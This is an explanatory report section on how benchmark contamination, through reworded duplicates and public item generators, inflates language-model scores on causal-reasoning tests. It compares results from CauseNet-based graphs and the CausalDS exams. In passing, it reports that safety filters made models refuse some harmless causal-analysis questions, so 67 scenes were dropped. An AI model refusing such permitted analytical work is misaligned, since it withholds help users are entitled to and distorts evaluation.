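All of these checks can miss a model that has trained on reworded versions of the test items. A search for the original wording will not find them, and a model may have learned to solve an item without being able to recite it. In their study of semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched by meaning. They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its much larger pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each item in the two programming benchmarks, they took training texts from the most similar 0.1% and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

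The second step is necessary because similar embeddings often belong to different problems. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 15% to 40% were not duplicates. The researchers checked 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It had also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other, so the study probably underestimates contamination. All the standard filters together removed only 11% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones.

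The judge would be even more important for causal items. Embeddings barely distinguish a causal claim from its reverse, so a search for a causal graph would also find texts that contradict its answer key.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much such duplicates raise scores. In the more realistic of their two experiments, they trained two versions of each model on 10,000 examples. One version saw only ordinary examples, while the other saw 500 duplicates among them, four for each of 125 MuSR items. Four duplicates per item matches their estimate of the natural rate for any single item. But duplicating all 125 items at once made duplicates 5% of the training set, which may be more than a real training set contains for one benchmark.

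Duplicates raised scores on the other 125 MuSR items, as described earlier, but exact copies did not always do so. Olmo 3 scored 51.2% on those items after training on exact copies, 51.0% after clean training and about 62% after training on reworded duplicates. The difference between exact copies and reworded duplicates was not statistically significant, and it was very small for the two Qwen models. Removing exact copies from the training data clearly does not solve the problem, because reworded duplicates can also raise scores.

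### Does training on a generator's output teach the skill?

The same question arises on a larger scale when a generator is public, because developers can produce as many training items as they like. A higher score after such training is deserved if the training improved the skill that the benchmark measures, but misleading if it improved only performance on that generator's items.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In Spiesberger and colleagues' other experiment, the 20-point gain on unseen MuSR items did not carry over to True Detective, another set of mystery stories. True Detective might have been too hard to show any improvement, since Olmo 3 initially scored only 28% and guessing gives about 24%. Reworded MBPP items, however, raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%, while exact copies of MBPP items did not raise it.

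In the PhantomWiki experiments, rewarding models for correct answers improved their performance on real questions, but training them on worked solutions did not.

For causal graphs, the closest evidence comes from Babakov and colleagues, who trained models on most of their published graphs and tested them on the remaining one. Across all graph sizes, training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's errors per true arrow from 2.21 to 1.43 but slightly raised GPT-4o's, from 1.00 to 1.10. Llama often gave answers in the wrong format before training, so part of its improvement may come from better formatting rather than better causal reasoning. The experiment also used only 35 graphs, too few to show how training on thousands of generated graphs would affect errors.

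Training on graphs from Li and Russo's generator could teach a model the answers as well as the patterns produced by the three sampling methods. Each graph has about 12 links, so around 17,000 graphs could in principle cover all 197,806 links in the high-precision CauseNet. A developer could also train on CauseNet directly, since it is free to download. Either kind of training could teach a model some real causes along with the web's errors, and it would make new graphs from the same knowledge base much less useful as a test.

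### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to keep the random seed private, so that nobody outside the team knows which graphs the program will draw. The seed has to be long and random, because anyone with the public code could find a small one by trying the first million whole numbers. The designer can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before the test and reveal the seed afterwards, which lets others confirm that the designer did not choose the graphs to favour a particular model.

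Keeping the seed private protects only the particular items generated from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can replace a leaked JustLogic test set but cannot stop a developer from training on the generator's templates and recurring patterns. Testing a model through a company's online service also reveals the questions to that company. If the questions are built from CauseNet, the company could look up the answers too.

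For a stronger test, the designer could hold back some types of structure, for example by publishing a generator with two sampling methods and keeping a third for testing. In *Project Auto-World*, a network that had learned puzzles from one sampler did much worse on puzzles from others, so the third method could expose a model that had learned only the public types. Varying the wording would also help. Leban and colleagues criticise causal test sets whose variety comes from a limited number of templates. But new structures may be harder, which could lower a model's score even if it had not memorised the public types. To check this, the designer needs to compare it with a model that has not trained on the generator, which may be difficult to find. New structures also offer no protection against a model that has learned the individual links.

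The strongest defence against answering from memory is to change the knowledge base, because only new facts can protect against it. A designer could run CauseNet's extraction program on recent text, or remove every link that occurs often in an open training collection. However, most causal relations in recent text are old, and the rare links left after filtering have the least support. Changing the knowledge base may also change the test's difficulty, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable.

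Babakov and colleagues suggest a smaller change, paraphrasing the variable names. This could stop a model from recognising a published graph, but they warn that it may also change what the variables mean. It would help little with CauseNet graphs, since a model that knows floods close roads will probably also know that flooding makes roads impassable.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one, on which models already score well above chance. If a new model improves on the CauseNet graphs but not on a recent graph drawn by experts, it may have learned the generator or the knowledge base. The comparison is only a warning sign, because the two tests can differ in difficulty and the expert graph may also have leaked into the training data.

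## What models have scored and how to read the scores

Li and Russo used their 54 graphs to test whether a language model's knowledge can improve a statistical method for causal discovery. This knowledge helped a lot on graphs with 5 points but only slightly on graphs with 15. The language model did about as well on the small random graphs as on public networks of the same size, but the two sets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish how much memorisation inflates scores on public networks.

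### How Li and Russo ran the experiment

Their statistical method, ABAPC, looks for causes by testing which variables are independent of each other. In the rain example, floods and delivery delays are related, but the relation should disappear once we know whether the road is closed. With limited data, some of these tests give wrong results that contradict others. ABAPC drops the least certain results until the rest fit a DAG.

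A second version, ABAPC-LLM, adds a language model that uses the variables' names and descriptions to list the arrows that must exist and those that cannot. Li and Russo ask the model five times and keep only the arrows that appear in all five lists. A required arrow can set the direction of a link that the data support, but cannot add a link. Li and Russo tried two small models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and report most results for the Google model.

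The experiment used 50 separate datasets for each graph. The graphs and the model answers stayed the same across all 50, so the reported spread mostly reflects chance variation in the data and does not show how much the results would change with new graphs. The experiment was repeated on six public networks with 5 to 20 variables.

They also ran LLM-BFS, which builds a graph solely by querying the language model. Because of its cost, they ran it once per graph.

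### Measuring how close a graph is

Structural Hamming distance counts the changes that would turn the proposed graph into the true one. Each change adds, removes or reverses one arrow. Suppose that a model answers the rain example with these six arrows:

- heavy rain → flood (correct)
- heavy rain → landslide (correct)
- flood → road closure (correct)
- road closure → landslide (reversed)
- heavy rain → road closure (an indirect effect)
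- heavy rain → delivery delay (an indirect effect)

It has also missed the arrow from road closure to delivery delay. One reversal, two removals and one addition make a distance of 4. Precision, the share of proposed arrows that are correct, is 3/6. Recall, the share of true arrows that the model found, is 3/5. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 3 / (6 + 5) ≈ 0.55.

A reversed arrow adds only 1 to the distance, but it lowers both precision and recall. The table compares this answer with two others.

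| Answer | Distance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six arrows above | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| All five true arrows and the four indirect effects | 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| No arrows | 5 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The first two answers have the same distance, although the second contains every true arrow. An empty graph is only one step worse, so a method can get a respectable distance on a sparse graph by proposing very few arrows.

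### Results on the random graphs

The next table gives average distance (lower is better) and F1 (higher is better) for each graph size. MPC is a simpler statistical method that supplies ABAPC's independence tests, and MPC-LLM is MPC with the same lists from the language model added.

| Method | Distance, 5 points | F1, 5 points | Distance, 10 points | F1, 10 points | Distance, 15 points | F1, 15 points |
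|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.89 | 0.31 | 28.25 | 0.18 | 63.77 | 0.12 |
| No arrows | 5.3 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Language model only (LLM-BFS) | 2.67 | 0.63 | 13.28 | 0.44 | 18.83 | 0.36 |
| MPC | 3.29 | 0.60 | 7.06 | 0.58 | 8.81 | 0.62 |
| MPC-LLM | 1.50 | 0.80 | 6.21 | 0.63 | 7.87 | 0.67 |
| ABAPC | 2.03 | 0.67 | 6.17 | 0.61 | 7.90 | 0.63 |
| ABAPC-LLM | 1.23 | 0.81 | 5.63 | 0.65 | 7.55 | 0.65 |

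Adding the model's knowledge to ABAPC cut the distance by 39% on graphs with 5 points, 9% on those with 10 and 4% on those with 15. The gain is small on large graphs partly because an independence test can wrongly remove a link before the model's arrow can orient it. In the 15-point graphs from the lower-triangle method, this blocked 14% of the chances to use a correct arrow from the model. The five-way vote also leaves only about five required arrows per graph on average, while the average graph has nearly twelve links.

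Changing a statistical threshold affected the results as much as adding the language model. In their main results, Li and Russo treat two variables as dependent only if chance would produce such a strong relation less than 1% of the time. When they relaxed this to 5%, MPC's distance on 15-point graphs fell from 8.81 to 7.29 without any language model, a larger improvement than the model's lists had produced. The lists still helped both methods at 5%, but MPC-LLM now had a higher F1 than ABAPC-LLM at every graph size. The finding that a model's knowledge helps is therefore more robust than the ranking of the two combined methods.

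The model-only method's F1 fell from 0.63 on graphs with 5 points to 0.44 at 10 points and 0.36 at 15. Measured by distance, it did worse on the two larger sizes than a method that proposes no arrows. But the F1 of random guessing fell even faster, so the model's F1 went from about 2.0 times the random score at 5 points to 2.4 times at 10 and 2.9 times at 15. The falling F1 therefore does not show that the model knows less about the concepts in larger graphs.

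The score of a combined system is also a poor measure of the language model inside it. Across the 54 graphs, gemini-2.5-flash unanimously gave 476 required or forbidden arrows, compared with 129 for gpt-5-mini. On the 43 graphs where both models had given at least one, ABAPC-LLM's distance at 5 points was 1.19 with gemini-2.5-flash and 1.60 with gpt-5-mini. At 10 points it was 5.98 and 5.76, and at 15 points 7.51 and 7.58. The large graphs were almost equally accurate despite the very different advice, because they depended mostly on the data.

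Adding the model's lists lowered F1 by 0.12 on average where the lists were poor and the independence tests were good. With names but no descriptions, the largest average loss was only 0.01.

### Do models do better on public networks?

A model that has memorised the public networks should do better on them than on random graphs it has never seen in full. The model-only method gives the most direct comparison because it uses no data.

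| Graph | Variables | True arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Random, average of 18 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Survey | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Random, average of 18 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Sachs | 11 | 17 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
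| Random, average of 18 | 15 | 17.0 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The method's F1 on five-node graphs is nearly the same for public and random graphs, but its errors are opposite. On the public graphs Cancer and Earthquake, it found every true arrow but added as many false ones. On the random graphs, most of the arrows it proposed were right, but it missed almost half of the true ones.

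The public result doesn't look like recitation. A model that recited the Cancer network would list only its four arrows, but LLM-BFS proposed eight. The extra four may be the network's four indirect effects, such as the effect of smoking on an X-ray through cancer. Structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect of changing one on the other, supports this reading. It was 0 for the four smallest public networks, so the extra arrows caused no such errors. Still, LLM-BFS builds its graph step by step, so it might not prompt a model to recite a graph it knows.

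Precision is higher on the random graphs partly because a larger share of their pairs are linked. In the five-point random graphs, an average of 5.3 of the 10 pairs have a link, compared with 4 in Cancer and Earthquake. A method that linked every pair, and got the direction right wherever a link exists, would therefore have a precision of 0.53 on the random graphs and 0.40 on the public ones. We would expect lower recall if the random graphs contain obscure or mistaken links from web text that a good model would not predict.

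For Li and Russo's lists of required arrows, gemini-2.5-flash had an average F1 of 0.40 on the public networks and 0.45 on the CauseNet graphs when given only names, before any vote across the five lists. There were only six public networks and scores varied widely, so the true difference could easily be 0.2 in either direction. When the model was also given descriptions, the averages were 0.56 on the public networks and 0.45 on the CauseNet graphs. Li and Russo suggest that the higher quality on public networks may come from pretraining, but for required arrows the public networks score higher only when the model also has descriptions.

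### Why the comparison does not isolate memory

Memorisation is only one of several differences between the two sets, and some of the others could hide its effect:

- Some public names are cryptic. The variables in Survey are the single letters A, S, E, O, R and T, and Sachs uses protein abbreviations such as Akt and Mek. This lowers public scores when the model receives only names.
- A language model wrote the descriptions after it had received information about the true graph. Its instructions were to avoid revealing any causal links, but the descriptions may still contain hints. Li and Russo treat them as an upper limit on how informative such text could be.
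- The graphs differ in size and density, and so in how well guessing works.
- Errors in CauseNet lower scores on the random graphs only.

Equal scores are therefore compatible with a large benefit from memory on the public networks, or with none.

A better control would pair each public network with an unpublished one that has the same structure, equally familiar concepts and an answer key checked by experts. In the Cancer network, two causes lead to one condition, which has two effects. In its unpublished match, a flat battery and an empty fuel tank could each stop a car from starting, which leads to a missed appointment and a call to a mechanic. The tester would write out all names in full and leave out descriptions for both networks. If a model consistently did better on the public networks, memory would be the most likely reason, although no two sets of concepts are equally familiar in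 every respect.

For future models, comparing published with unpublished graphs would give a clearer answer if the designer chose at random which to publish, say half of a set of 140. If F1 varies between graphs as much as it did for the names-only lists, 70 graphs in each half would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.1. This would measure the effect of publishing new graphs, but not how much a model gains from the decades of tutorials about Asia.

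### Scores on CausalDS

The CausalDS benchmark tests reasoning from a supplied description, so it defines its own correct answers. Each item comes from a scene with a hidden causal model, a story that describes the model's arrows, and often a table of data. In most scenes, the generator takes one or two variable names from CauseNet and has a language model invent the rest. Results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues replaced the stories and names but kept the underlying problems, which suggests that the answers did not depend on familiar pairs of concepts.

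Many questions ask about the size or direction of an effect, and some have no answer. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Nobody has measured how easily water passes through the soil, which affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion. Under the benchmark's assumptions, even unlimited data without that measurement would not determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion. Such an effect is called not identifiable, and a model asked to estimate it should abstain.

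The researchers ran twelve models three times on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix modelled on published causal studies. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with noisier measurements and more questions about effects. The table gives the percentage correct on items that the grader marks right or wrong, including yes-or-no questions, signs, labels and decisions to abstain. The abstention columns cover the items where the model should have abstained or did abstain. A lower overall score is better.

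| Model | Right-or-wrong items, realistic | Right-or-wrong items, hard | Abstention, realistic | Abstention, hard | Overall, realistic | Overall, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 90.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 45.8 | 67.2 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 48.3 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 83.9 | 48.0 | 83.0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
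| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 52.1 | 84.1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 34.4 | 48.6 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 72.1 | 71.7 | 47.9 | 63.4 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 56.8 | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 54.6 | 74.2 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5 | 57.6 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 0.39 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
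| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 47.4 | 29.1 | 35.2 | 0.66 | 1.59 |

GPT-6 Astra's 96.1% means about 33 of 34 items correct per run. Its lead over the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, is about five items, so the exact gap is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra was also the most consistent model, answering 94% of these items correctly in all three runs. Gemma 4 26B answered 79% correctly at least once but only 41% in all three.

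Scores on the realistic exam differ mostly because some models are better than others at abstaining when they should. On the other right-or-wrong items, every model scored between 82% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest of these scores, partly because safety filters blocked some of the questions. Leban and colleagues removed 67 of 686 candidate scenes for triggering such refusals before they drew the hard exam, so the model's higher score there does not mean that the hard questions were easier for it.

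Scores differ sharply by kind of task among the four models that did best overall on the hard exam. Each cell gives the percentage correct on right-or-wrong items, first in the realistic exam and then in the hard exam.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and how an effect is identifiable | 100 / 100 | 48 / 87 | 57 / 88 | 48 / 92 |
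| Estimating an average effect | 100 / 100 | 56 / 66 | 44 / 86 | 78 / 87 |
| Diagnosing bias | 100 / 100 | 33 / 50 | 58 / 67 | 25 / 61 |
| Estimating what would have happened to the treated group without treatment | 83 / 81 | 83 / 76 | 92 / 86 | 100 / 85 |

Some of these cells are based on only a few items. In the average-effects row, the percentages cover only the decision to abstain, because the grader scores numerical estimates separately.

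Those numerical answers explain why GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam. The overall score averages three kinds of loss, weighted by the number of tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, 97 right-or-wrong items had an error rate of 0.096, 93 numerical items had an error measure of 1.475, and 10 items that ask for sets or graphs had a typical loss of about zero:

(97 × 0.096 + 93 × 1.475 + 10 × 0) / 200 ≈ 0.73.

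The numerical items contribute 0.69 of this total. GPT-6 Astra's single estimates were fairly accurate, but its intervals often missed the true value. All twelve models' 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was in about the right place but too narrow. The separate scores are therefore a better guide than the overall one to whether a model reasons well about causes.

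Recovering the graph was the easiest part of the realistic exam. In 17 tasks, models had to draw the graph that a story described. Across twelve models and three runs, 606 of 612 answers were perfect, and three of the six failures were safety refusals. The model-only method in Li and Russo's experiment had an F1 of at most 0.63 on random graphs. CausalDS used mostly newer models, but the contrast still suggests that the hard part of the CauseNet test is identifying the links in the answer key without a description of them, rather than writing down a causal graph.

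### Are the models only repeating causal claims?

A high score on new items shows that a model can do more than recite those items, but the model may still depend on causal claims that people wrote down. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models are not causal even when they answer causal questions correctly. Their argument starts from a theorem that observations cannot determine causes without further assumptions. For example, countries that eat more chocolate tend to have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. This could be because chocolate produces laureates or because wealth increases both.

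Language models can get around this limit because text contains conclusions as well as observations. A scientist could infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while a model can get the same answer from a Wikipedia article. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models succeed when their training text contains such causal facts, and that they learn correlations between the facts without understanding the mechanism. This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since they learn false claims in the same way.

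The argument applies strongly to the CauseNet test, because the answer key and much of the models' knowledge both come from the web. A high score would show wide knowledge of what people believe about causes, but not that the model could find a cause nobody had described.

One reply is that a fact's source does not make it less true or useful. Most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing it. Zečević and colleagues themselves accept that, for a given question, it matters whether the model has the right causal fact, not where the fact came from. This is a good defence of using a model to suggest known causes, provided someone checks them, but it does not help when the right answer is missing from the training text or the text is wrong.

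CausalDS provides stronger evidence of reasoning. Its scenes are newly invented, so a model can't have memorised whether an effect in them is identifiable and has to apply general rules to the causal links in each story. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered every such question about average effects on both exams. It may have learned the rules from textbooks, as students do, but we normally count applying a rule to a new case as reasoning.

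Other models' mistakes look more like the behaviour that Zečević and colleagues describe. The subsidy in the irrigation scene is what statisticians call an instrument, something that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. Textbooks present instruments as a way to estimate effects despite hidden causes, although estimating the average effect this way requires further assumptions. Leban and colleagues found that an instrument often led models to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not. On scenes built around an instrument, scores ranged from 31% to 95% on the realistic exam and from 30% to 100% on the hard exam, with GPT-6 Astra highest on both. The weaker models seem to have responded to a familiar pattern with the answer that usually goes with it.
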